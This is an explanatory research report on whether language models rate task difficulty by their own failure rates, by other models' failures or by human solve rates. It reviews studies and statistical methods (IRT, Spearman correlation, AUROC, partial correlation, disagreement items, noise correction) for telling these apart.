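# Do language models rate difficulty by their own failures or by human standards?

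## Whose difficulty can a rating describe?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rate the difficulty of a task, say from 1 to 10, before attempting it. Exam writers would like to have such ratings because the usual way to learn how hard a new question is, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, is to try it first on a large group of real test takers. Software that divides work between a cheap model and an expensive one also needs to predict where the cheap model will fail. These forecasts are about different solvers, test takers in one case and a model in the other, and a rating of "7 out of 10" alone doesn't show which solver it is about.

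A model's difficulty ratings can be self-referential, meaning they follow its own failures, or human-referenced, meaning they follow how hard people find the tasks. Suppose people solve one task 30% of the time and a model solves it 95% of the time, while people solve a second task 98% of the time and the model solves it only 40% of the time. If the model's ratings are self-referential, it will rate the first task easy and the second hard. If they are human-referenced, the order will flip, and the model will rate as easy a task it usually gets wrong.

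Some tasks are hard for people but easier for models, and others are the reverse. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which all three human judgments were wrong, and a manual inspection found no single reason why. Three judgments per item is thin evidence about people in general, but the direction is clear enough. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words with the opposite pattern, which over 80% of human puzzle solvers found but models missed more than 92% of the time.

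A rating might also follow what is hard for language models in general, since they learn from much the same text and probably share many weak spots. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction*, the models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard (an average correlation of 0.457) more than any one of them agreed with human solvers. The two kinds of agreement were measured at different levels of detail, so the gap is only suggestive. If other models solve the second invented task 90% of the time, this model has a weakness they don't share, and a rating that follows its peers would miss it just as a human-referenced one would. With only two tasks, a peer-following rating has to put them in the same order as one of the other two kinds of rating (ties aside), which is one reason studies of this question need many tasks.

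### Failure rates and solve rates

A rating model's own failure rate is the share of its repeated attempts at a task that are wrong. To estimate it, a researcher runs the model K times on the same task, counts the correct answers, c, and computes 1 − c/K. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) hold that difficulty "depends on the actor facing the task". They used K = 50 for small models but only K = 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, because attempts cost money.

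Five attempts give a coarse estimate of a model's solve rate. A model with a true solve rate of 40% will fail all five about 8% of the time, and will then seem unable to solve the task. At that solve rate, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 22 percentage points with five attempts and 7 with fifty. A rating can therefore look unrelated to the model's failures partly because so few attempts measure the failure rate imprecisely.

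A model's own failure rate on a task also changes with the wording of the prompt. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) had 38 models answer four versions of each of 60 graduate microeconomics problems, five times per version. Adding the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." raised the chance of a correct final answer by about 6 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged lowered it by about 12 points.

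A model's failure rate also depends on its reasoning budget, meaning how much it may write out for itself before it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems and measured success rates of 86.6% on its low reasoning setting, 91.4% on medium and 92.0% on high. The same underlying network therefore fails about 13% of the time on the low setting and 8% on the high setting.

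How hard a task looks also depends on how success is counted over several attempts. For the task that the model solves 40% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, so by that rule the task looks easy. If the model must instead submit its most common answer from five attempts, voting helps when the wrong answers are widely spread, but when they are all the same, the model succeeds only 32% of the time, which is worse than with a single attempt.

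A prompt that asks for a difficulty rating rarely specifies whether the solver will get one attempt or five, or how long it may reason. Even a model that knew its own failures perfectly would have to guess these conditions.

The peer failure rate is the share of other language models, or of their attempts, that get the task wrong. It depends on which models are in the pool. If most of them are weak, nearly every task looks hard. For this reason, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, picked 12 models from across a public ranking, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each model up to 32 times per question.

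The human solve rate is the share of a stated group of people who answer the task correctly. The group has to be stated because ability varies among people, as it does among models. One of the datasets that Li and colleagues use consists of questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each answered by more than 300 medical students in field tests. Most adults would fail a question that most of those students get right.

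### Item response theory

Raw percentages become awkward when different solvers have attempted different tasks. A question that only strong students saw will show a high solve rate whether or not it is easy. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating two things together from a table of right and wrong answers: how able each test taker is and how difficult each question is. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, uses this formula:

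P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success depends only on the gap between the solver's ability and the question's difficulty. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A solver with ability 1 facing a question of difficulty 2 has a gap of −1 and succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e), about 27%. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so the fitting procedure searches for values that would make the observed table of answers likely.

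Sun and colleagues prefer IRT to the plain failure rate across models because it matters which models failed a question as well as how many. This is right when the solvers have attempted different questions. But when every solver has attempted every question equally often, the one-parameter IRT model ranks the questions exactly as their raw failure rates do and changes only the spacing between them. For studies that compare rankings on data like this, the choice of measure matters less than it may seem.

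More importantly here, the formula assumes that each task has one difficulty, the same for every solver, so a task that is harder for one solver must be harder for all of them. The two invented tasks violate this assumption. If we treat the people as one average test taker, their solve rates of 30% and 98% imply that the first task is 4.7 units harder than the second. The model's rates of 95% and 40% imply that it is 3.3 units easier, so no single pair of difficulties fits both the people and the model.

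Researchers therefore fit the formula to one population at a time. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a collection of six datasets with difficulty scores, bases those scores on people's real-world attempts or on models' results on a public leaderboard. Li and colleagues fit the Rasch formula to 21 language models, treating them as a class of artificial students, and keep the difficulty values from human field tests separate. Human and model answers both yield a number called "difficulty", so readers have to check whose answers went into an IRT score.

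### Spearman correlation and AUROC

Two statistics carry most of the evidence on whether ratings follow anything. A small invented example shows how both work.

| Task | Rating (1–10) | Own failure rate | Share of people who fail | One attempt by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0% | 10% | right |
| B | 4 | 10% | 5% | right |
| C | 5 | 30% | 40% | wrong |
| D | 7 | 20% | 50% | right |
| E | 9 | 80% | 60% | wrong |

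Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no overall trend) to 1 (identical). The tasks rank A, B, C, D, E from easiest to hardest by rating, and A, B, D, C, E by the model's own failure rate, so C and D each differ by one place. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tasks and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S = 2 and n = 5, which gives 0.9.

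AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs only a right or wrong result for each task. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed task got a higher difficulty rating than a randomly chosen solved one, with ties counting half. In the last column, the model fails C and E and solves A, B and D, so there are six pairs of one failed and one solved task. The failed task has the higher rating in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ratings would give 0.5 on average.

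In this example, neither statistic can distinguish a self-referential rating from a human-referenced one, though both look like good scores for a model that knows its own limits. The ratings also have a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the share of people who fail, since only A and B change places, and predicting the model's failures from the human results alone would again give an AUROC of 0.83. Distinguishing the two kinds of rating requires further tools, such as partial correlation (the correlation left between two quantities after accounting for a third) or disagreement items, on which people and the model get opposite results.

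Both statistics also depend only on the order of the ratings. A model that compressed the same five ratings into the range from 9.1 to 9.5 would score just as well, so a high value on either statistic is not evidence that a rating of 7 corresponds to any particular chance of failure.

### The solver in the prompt and the solver in the answer

Some prompts do not specify whose difficulty the model should rate. *Think How to Think* (2025), a paper on how to stop models from reasoning too long about simple questions, asks for a rating from 1 to 10 based on complexity, required knowledge and effort, but does not say whose effort. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asks a model to sort four exam questions from easiest to hardest for itself, then compares that order with the model's record on the same questions. The record is not purely a failure rate, because it combines correctness with the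 number of tokens (word fragments) the model used.

Models can also be prompted to rate difficulty for someone else. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), 12 models rate the difficulty of exam questions from 0 to 100 for the intended examinees, without being told anything about those examinees' ability or background. In some of their conditions, Li and colleagues tell the model to suppose that it is a weak student taking the exam.

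Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, come closest to changing only the solver named in the prompt. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rate the same tasks in two separate runs, once for "a typical LLM" and once for a typical college graduate, using nearly identical wording. Even in the first run, Claude was rating difficulty for its peers rather than for itself. Because 10 means very easy on their scale, anyone comparing the ratings with failure rates has to flip the sign. They caution that ratings from a single model may not match the true difficulty for either group.

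Naming a solver in the prompt does not guarantee that the rating reflects how hard the problem is for that solver. A model asked about itself may repeat what textbooks treat as hard, and a model asked about students may underrate problems that are easy for it. Only a comparison with measured failure and solve rates can show whose difficulty the rating reflects.

Studies can confuse difficulty for humans with difficulty for the model. Li and colleagues asked models, in the role of an educator or test developer, to estimate the difficulty of exam questions, and gave them the correct answers. They then compared those ratings with the models' own errors, found a weak link, and concluded that models lack insight into their limitations. The link is weak, but that doesn't justify the conclusion. A model that followed the instructions and judged how students would do would give ratings that fit its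 own errors poorly wherever its errors differ from theirs. A study of whether models can predict their own failures has to ask them about those failures.

Human difficulty is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean how often people fail a task or how hard they say it is. Models learn mostly from text, which is full of signs of how hard people consider a task, such as a chapter marked "advanced", a forum post complaining about a problem, or the position of a question in a contest paper. Text contains far fewer solve rates from field tests. The two sources can conflict. An intimidating integral may have a high solve rate because every student drills it for weeks, while most of the class may fail a short word problem that contains a trap but has no reputation for being hard. Li and colleagues cite evidence that even experts' judgments of difficulty agree only weakly with difficulty estimated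 from students' answers.

In this report, a human-referenced rating may follow either people's results on a problem or its reputation for difficulty. If a model's ratings correlate poorly with human solve rates, they may still reproduce what people write about difficulty, errors included, rather than follow the model's own failures.

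## Do people and language models fail on the same tasks?

Only tasks on which people and a model get different results can show whether the model's difficulty ratings follow human failures or its own. It therefore matters how many such tasks there are, what kind they are, and whether people or the model do better on them.

### Exam questions and word puzzles

The largest sample of human results comes from South Korea's college entrance exam, which about half a million people sit each year. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, collected 339 of its mathematics questions from 2014 to 2025, along with the share of examinees who got each one wrong. They ran a wide range of models on the questions and averaged the models' accuracy on each. When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, human error rates accounted for 27% of the variance in that average (a correlation of −0.52).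 With reasoning, the figure fell to 18%.

That link is real but loose, and with so many examinees, noise in the human figures can't be the reason. The difference in format may weaken the link slightly, since 203 of the questions were multiple-choice for the examinees but short-answer for the models. Taken together, the models with reasoning solved 83% of the questions that at most half of examinees missed, and 59% of those that more than three quarters missed. So the models do worse where people do worse, but they still solve most of the questions that most people miss. Li and colleagues also found exam questions that are hard for people but that nearly all of their models solve.

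Each Dutch puzzle in *The Shared Word* gives three clues to different senses of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. Nine native speakers supplied three answers for each of 200 puzzles and got 54% right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 72.5% right on the puzzles that all three human answers missed and 95.3% on those that all three got right. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the figures were 31.4% and 78.9%.

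Part of this overlap arises because people and models both learn words by encountering them, so both have trouble with rare ones. Models and people both solve a puzzle more often when its answer is more common in Dutch news text (a correlation of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people).

### Tasks that people find easy

The spelling puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction* come from the New York Times game Spelling Bee. A solver gets seven letters, one of them required, and lists as many English words as possible. The study covers 58 puzzles containing 2,710 words to find, with results from 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. Models tended to miss the words that more people missed, but the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model.

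Some exceptions are odd. About 91% of people found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. The models also missed "papa" and "toon" more than 90% of the time, although these are ordinary words that must occur often in their training text.

Three features of the set-up make such figures hard to interpret. The human solvers could use hints. A model that stopped listing words early would "miss" every word it hadn't reached, which isn't quite the same as failing a question. And 30 of the 39 model configurations belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen3, whose members found few words in general. The Qwen3 results alone don't account for the exceptions, though. Even if the Qwen3 configurations missed "toon" every time, the other nine must have missed it at least two thirds of the time to produce the overall rate of 92.3%. All of these models date from 2025, and these results don't show whether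 current ones still miss the same words.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a set of elementary questions from Google, shows a stronger reversal. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The paper compares their accuracy with that of 18 models on the 136 questions that passed later checks. Across 19 subcategories, human and model accuracy had a Spearman correlation of −0.64. People scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and highest on questions about images (84%), while the models scored 98% and 83% respectively. Logical deduction was the hardest subcategory for people, but the models almost always solved it. Counting objects in a picture was among the easiest for people and among the hardest for models.

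The way the questions were chosen helped make the correlation negative. At least one of five models had to fail a question at least once in four attempts for it to be included. Reviewers also had to judge the question easy for people and a model's failure on it absurd. The first rule removes tasks that are easy for everyone, such as adding two small numbers, and the second removes tasks that are hard for everyone, such as an olympiad problem. People and models agree on those tasks, so removing them can turn a positive correlation negative. The −0.64 therefore doesn't apply to tasks in general, but it does show that models do worse than people with no special training on some kinds of task, such as counting objects.

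Within the final set, models were no more accurate on questions that all four people solved (89%) than on questions that three of the four solved (93%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the split between the two groups is probably luck. If 90% of people can solve a question, four people will all solve it 66% of the time, and exactly three will solve it 29% of the time. The two groups of questions may therefore have differed little in how hard they were for people.

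Models tended to fail on the same prompts. Each question in the set has three close variants. In groups of four where at least three models failed one or more prompts, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected by chance. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, even though reviewers had checked that all four prompts followed the same logic. For a prompt like that, other models' failures would be a good basis for rating difficulty, while human results on the original question would help little.

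### Code and research work

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked seven small models to predict the output of 20 short functions, a task that 50 computer science students had attempted in an earlier study. Each function came in five versions, from the original to one with meaningless names and a scrambled order of execution. The altered versions were obfuscated, meaning that they were rewritten to be hard to read without changing what they did. For the four models trained to reason step by step, accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.30 to 0.47. For the other three, the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.10.

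Le and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle for the same reasons people do, while models without reasoning training fail for different reasons. The evidence for this contrast is limited. The highest correlation, 0.47, comes from Phi-4 Mini, a Microsoft model that got only about 4% of its 2,500 attempts right, so a few easy functions could account for most of the correlation. However, the three models without reasoning training were right more often than Phi-4 Mini, so having too few correct answers doesn't explain why their results are unrelated to people's.

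The study also shows that the answer depends on which people the models are compared with. When the functions had misleading names, the most experienced students did better than on the original code (56% against 40%), perhaps because they stopped trusting the names and read the logic. No model showed that pattern, and the best one dropped from 64% to 52%. The students' 56% is fragile, though, because judging by the percentages, it comes from 15 correct answers out of 27.

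How long a task takes a person is another measure of human difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents, models that write and run code on their own, handle the company's research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. The agents' success therefore varies about threefold across tasks that take people roughly the same time. But time doesn't measure how often people fail. They may fail at four hours of inference coding much more often than at four hours of watching a training run.

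### Human labels are a poor stand-in for human results

Some researchers measure difficulty without using people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied item response theory to public results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six datasets to estimate how hard each question is for models. The estimates also held for newer Qwen3 models outside the original pool, which did steadily worse as the estimated difficulty rose. Difficulty for language models in general is therefore fairly stable, and a rating could track it.

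Kordi and colleagues then compared these estimates with what they call human-based measures, such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps in a solution. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps in a set of grade-school word problems. But neither measure was consistent across datasets. The number of steps was almost uncorrelated with difficulty in the competition problems (−0.08), and longer answers were associated with easier questions in a broad set of academic questions (−0.28).

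Kordi and colleagues infer that tasks are hard for models for different reasons than for people, but none of their measures records how many people got a question right. Grade level reflects when a school teaches a topic, and answer length is a property of the text. This matters on the Korean exam, where each question has both a point value assigned by examiners and an error rate among examinees. The point values accounted for 15% of the variance in model accuracy without reasoning and 5% with it, while the error rates accounted for 27% and 18%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the point values, because every question in this set is worth either three or four points. Still, weak correlations with labels probably exaggerate how much people's failures differ from models' failures.

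On these exam questions, then, models' results sit closer to the examinees' results than to the examiners' view of what is hard.

### Why the overlap varies

People's and models' failures overlap more when the same feature makes a task hard for both. In the Dutch puzzles, that feature is rare vocabulary. In the obfuscated Python functions, it seems to be the need to keep track of many intermediate states. The models' accuracy fell as the functions gained states (a modest correlation of −0.20), and people also did worse on the obfuscated versions.

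Human and model failures overlap little when they have causes that people and models don't share. Visual perception accounts for 73% of models' wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning did little to help. People, however, make mistakes on tedious work. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four people left one out or added one. Current models rarely make such mistakes, although the smallest ones sometimes do.

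The evidence suggests that reading tokens rather than letters is not the main cause of models' failures on spelling tasks, at least within the Qwen3 family. In those models, the number of tokens in a word did not help predict failure once its length in letters was known. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction* hypothesizes that models favour letter sequences that look likely, which would make them more likely to miss words such as "papa". Longer words are harder for both people and models, but the effect is larger for models. From four-letter words to words of seven letters or more, success fell by a factor of 1.3 for people and by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 71 for models.

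The correlation also depends on the range of tasks in a study. A test that ran from primary-school sums to research problems would almost certainly show a high correlation, because nearly all people and models do worse on the research problems. The Korean error rates cover only the questions worth three or four points and leave out the easiest ones, which probably lowers the correlation. So a correlation of 0.4 in one study can't be compared directly with 0.5 in another, and neither measures the overlap for a whole field such as mathematics.

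### Does the overlap shrink as models improve?

For each model, Park and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts its error rate on a question from the examinees' error rate. A slope of 1 means the model's error rate rises by one percentage point for each point in the human rate, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't change with the human rate. Turning on reasoning raised the slope from 0.44 to 0.88 for a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. For stronger models, reasoning lowered the slope, from 0.74 to 0.14 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 0.81 to 0.32 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With reasoning on, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a slope of 0.01.

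Some of this apparent rise and collapse is arithmetic, because a model that fails nearly everything or almost nothing has a nearly flat line. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, or about two wrong answers out of 339, so its line would be almost flat even if those were the two hardest questions. A model that fails 1% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones also has a shallow slope, even though it is ten times as likely to fail a hard question as an easy one.

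The Dutch puzzles allow both comparisons. The table turns the published accuracies into failure rates.

| Model | Failure rate where all three human answers were wrong | Failure rate where all three were right | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Instruct | 95.7% | 89.5% | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7% | 44.2% | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 21.1% | 47.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 4.7% | 22.8 | 5.9 |

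The gap grows and then shrinks, much as the slopes do in the Korean data, while the ratio keeps growing. The puzzles that all three people missed make up 21.5% of the set, but 36% of GPT-4.1's failures and 53% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, also solves many more of those puzzles, so the overlap has shrunk if measured by the number of shared failures but grown if measured by their share of the model's failures. On the spelling puzzles, the two strongest model families had the highest correlations with human difficulty, at 0.41 and 0.42, which is consistent with the growing ratio.

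These are averages, and models can still fail unexpectedly on individual questions. On one Korean question that 38% of examinees missed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly with a low reasoning budget. With more reasoning, it wrote thousands of tokens and got the question wrong in all five attempts. Park and colleagues found 11 such reversals for Qwen3-VL-32B among the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of examinees missed.

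They also argue that two models with similar scores can fail on nearly opposite kinds of questions. Their measure is based on the share of questions on which a model's error rate is higher than the examinees'. It equals the drop in this share from reasoning on hard questions minus the drop on easy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores +24.3 points and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores −4.0, at comparable accuracy. Reasoning clearly helped the two models on different kinds of questions. But the measure records a change, so it doesn't by itself show where the remaining failures are, and a model may score high because, without reasoning, it did worse than the examinees on more of the hard questions.

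The disagreements are mostly on puzzles that people miss and the model solves, which is the more awkward problem for anyone testing difficulty ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol solves about 31 of the 43 Dutch puzzles that all three people missed, and fails the equivalent of fewer than 3 of the 57 that all three solved. A rating based on human performance would therefore be too pessimistic about the model on many puzzles and too optimistic on hardly any.

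Tasks of the second kind mostly have to come from sets that researchers build to make models fail, and even those sets now have few left. On the 544 prompts of *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.8% with one attempt per prompt and 97.9% with four. Nearly all of its failures are therefore on about a dozen prompts that it gets wrong every time.

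## How can the two kinds of rating be told apart?

When people and a model fail on many of the same tasks, difficulty ratings that follow human results will also correlate with the model's failures. To tell which the ratings follow, a researcher can remove the overlap statistically, use only tasks on which people and the model differ, or compare the model with a second one. The researcher can also change the question or the model and see whether the ratings change.

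### Partial correlation

Let R be the ratings, O the model's own failure rates and H human difficulty, here the share of people who fail each task. The partial correlation between ratings and own failures, with human difficulty removed, is

(r_RO − r_RH × r_OH) / √((1 − r_RH²)(1 − r_OH²))

where r_RO is the ordinary correlation between R and O, and likewise for the other pairs. Suppose the ratings correlate 0.30 with own failures and 0.60 with human difficulty, and those two correlate 0.50 with each other. The top line is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0. The ratings fit the model's failures only as well as human difficulty alone would make them. With the roles swapped, the partial correlation with human difficulty is (0.60 − 0.30 × 0.50) / √(0.91 × 0.75), or about 0.54. These ratings are human-referenced, although a study that reported only the 0.30 could present it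 as modest self-knowledge.

Controlling for human difficulty isn't enough to show that a model rates difficulty by its own failures, because the ratings may follow what is hard for language models in general. Suppose the peer failure rate (how often other models fail each item) correlates 0.60 with the ratings, 0.70 with the model's own failures and 0.40 with human difficulty, and that these three correlate with one another only because of it. The ratings will then correlate 0.42 (0.60 × 0.70) with the model's own failures. Controlling for human difficulty lowers this only to 0.38, while controlling for the peer failure rate lowers it to 0.

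Other models' results can predict a model's failures very well. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, scored each software issue by the share of 16 models that failed it, then used the scores to predict the failures of seven other models. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.92, although the scores included no results from those seven models.

To control for both human difficulty and the peer failure rate, the researcher applies the formula twice, first removing human difficulty from every correlation and then removing the peer failure rate from the results. The peer group has to exclude the rated model, as *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does with a pool of eight models. On two sets of mathematics problems, the full pool's failure rates correlated 0.354 and 0.535 with human-derived difficulty, so neither measure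 can replace the other.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that a positive result after both removals is necessary for self-reference but doesn't prove it, because the ratings may carry other information that the controls lack. For example, if all the peers are small models, ratings that reflect what is hard for large models in general will still give a positive result. A task's reputation for difficulty causes the same problem, since solve rates capture it only partly.

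Blandfort and Pawar applied this test to 12 models on nine measures of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. Most of the measures concerned conduct rather than correct answers. They correlated each model's predictions about itself with what it did, controlling for the other models' average behaviour. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the partial correlation was 0.04, with an error range that includes zero. It rose to 0.12 when they could see the exact test questions.

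To test whether ratings follow human difficulty more closely than the model's own failures, researchers can compare the ratings' partial correlations with each. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a study of which models fail together, recomputes the two estimates it compares on each of many random resamples and takes the range of their difference. A study of ratings could do the same by resampling tasks. Checking whether the two correlations' error ranges overlap is the wrong test, because both come from the same tasks.

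### Disagreement items

A more direct test uses only tasks that most people solve but the model usually fails, and tasks that most people fail but the model usually solves. The researcher computes the AUROC of the difficulty ratings for predicting the model's failures. Ratings based on the model's own failures will score above 0.5. Ratings based on human standards will score below 0.5, because the tasks the model usually fails are the ones most people solve. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous, because the ratings can follow neither standard or mix the two.

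The main obstacle is finding enough tasks that people solve and the model fails. Li and colleagues looked for questions that were in the easiest third for students but that fewer than half of their 21 models solved. Only about six questions in their SAT mathematics set qualified, 1.3% of the easiest third, and none did in the medical set. *The Shared Word* provides roughly 31 items of one kind and 3 of the other for GPT-5.6 Sol. With those numbers, random ratings would give an AUROC below 0.32 or above 0.68 about a third of the time.

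Some disagreements are due to luck. If a model solves each of 1,000 easy tasks 95% of the time, one attempt at each will produce about 50 failures, even though the model isn't particularly weak at any of them. Shi and Assunção measured this effect with two of Meta's Llama models that had attempted 522 software issues at least four times each. They repeatedly split the attempts into random halves. When the weaker model beat the stronger one on an issue in one half, it did so again in the other half 44% of the time, against 19% expected by chance. These repeated wins came from only about 15 issues. A careful study would therefore choose its disagreement items from one set of attempts and measure failure rates on another.

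Shi and Assunção also divided up the variation in outcomes. The difficulty of the issue accounted for 53%, differences between runs for 42%, and one model's strengths on particular issues for only 4.6%. Beyond the difficulty the two models share, a self-referential rating could reflect roughly that 4.6%. The share may be larger for models from different developers, since these two belong to one family.

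In the same way, questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong can separate a model's own failures from its peers' failures. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) use such questions in *Masked by Consensus* to test probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether it will answer correctly. They do this because models agree so often that one model's results can stand in for another's. They train the probes on all questions and test them only on the disagreements, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to predict the other model's result and reverse it.

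Ashuach and colleagues found that their probes scored lower on disagreement items than on the full set. They attribute the drop to these questions lying near the edge of the models' abilities. AUROC should therefore fall on these items even if the ratings are self-referential.

### Comparison with another model

If model A rates difficulty by its own failures, its ratings should predict A's failures better than they predict model B's failures, and better than B's ratings predict A's failures. Either result alone could have another explanation. A's ratings may fit B's failures poorly only because B's failure rates are noisier, and they may predict A's failures better than B's ratings do only because A judges difficulty better in general. Researchers can rule out both explanations by collecting ratings and failures from both models and showing that both results hold for each model.

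A model's statements may fit its own results best even if it has no special access to them, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this among 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. It found that a model's answers about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than its similarity to other models would predict.

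The best comparison for difficulty ratings is therefore a model nearly identical to the rated one. But two such models fail on nearly the same tasks, so this comparison, though the strictest, leaves the fewest disagreements to test.

The comparison should also be between single models, because averaging several models' predictions removes noise and gives the group an advantage. Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' predictions about themselves, averaged together, fitted a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24). When they scored each model's predictions separately, the fit was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. This near tie is better evidence than the averaged result that the predictions are generic.

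### Changing the solver in the prompt

The researcher can also keep the tasks fixed and ask how hard they are for different solvers, such as the model itself, language models in general, or a stated group of people. Each rating needs a fresh conversation, with the same scale and the same information about the task. If the model ranks the tasks in the same order for itself and for people, although their actual results rank the tasks differently, at least one set of ratings doesn't match the named solver's results. If the model gives different orders, the tasks it ranks as harder for itself than for people should be the ones on which it does relatively worse than people.

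Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked about either "you" or "capable AI agents in general". Answers about "you" had a correlation of 0.24 with the model's own behaviour, and answers about agents in general had a correlation of 0.28, a difference well within the error. On the one evaluation that measured correct answers, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.40. This second result is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because there was little to know about one model that wasn't also true of the others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in that evaluation was specific to one model.

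On that evaluation, models predicted higher scores when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A model can do this even if it can't predict which tasks it will fail, so a difference in average ratings between two prompts isn't evidence that it rates difficulty by its own failures.

A model's ratings of difficulty for people can also serve as a control. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, controls for a model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, and the paired prompts of Bhattacharyya and colleagues make a similar control possible. Such a guess may capture a task's reputation, which solve rates don't measure. But if the model judges people partly by its own performance, controlling for the guess will also remove some real self-reference.

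### Changing the model

Giving a model a calculator, a longer reasoning budget or more training changes its failure rate more on some tasks than on others, but does not change how hard the tasks are for people. If the model rates difficulty by its own failures, its ratings should change on the same tasks, whereas if it rates by human standards, they should stay the same. A researcher can test this by having the model rate and attempt the tasks before and after the change, then correlating the change in rating with the change in failure rate across tasks.

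Giving the model a calculator is a weak version of this test, because the prompt has to mention the calculator and the model can work out that it makes long multiplication easier for anyone. Training is a stronger version because the prompt can stay the same. But Blandfort and Pawar found that training four models on records of their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the models' new predictions partly described how they had behaved before. Researchers therefore have to measure the failure rates again after training.

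Comparing different models is a poor substitute. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, four reasoning models answered 88.2% of exam questions correctly, against 80.1% for four models without reasoning. When ranking the questions by difficulty for themselves, the reasoning models put 68.3% of pairs in the right order and the others 68.7%. The benchmark scores each model against its own record, so the rankings may have changed along with the records even though the scores were similar.

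### Noise

Noise in the ratings or the failure rates limits how strongly the two can correlate. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is real rather than noise. To estimate it for failure rates, the researcher splits the attempts into two halves, finds the correlation r between the two sets of failure rates, and computes 2r / (1 + r). If r is 0.33, the full set has a reliability of about 0.5.

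The correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.40 and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the failure rates and 0.9 for the ratings, the corrected correlation is 0.40 / √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.60. If the failure rates came from five attempts per task, fifty attempts would raise their reliability to about 0.91, and the observed correlation should rise to about 0.54.

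The correction assumes that errors in the two measurements are unrelated, and it is only approximate for Spearman correlations. The corrected value is also unstable when reliability is low. If the failure rates had a reliability of 0.2, the same correlation of 0.40 would become 0.94 after correction.

Peer failure rates are usually more reliable than one model's failure rates because they average over many models. In *FriendBench* (2026), for example, people and models judged how familiar two people were with each other. The cases that people found hard were also hard for the models on average, but this pattern was much noisier in individual models. A model's ratings may therefore correlate more strongly with peer failures than with its own failures, even when they depend more on its own.

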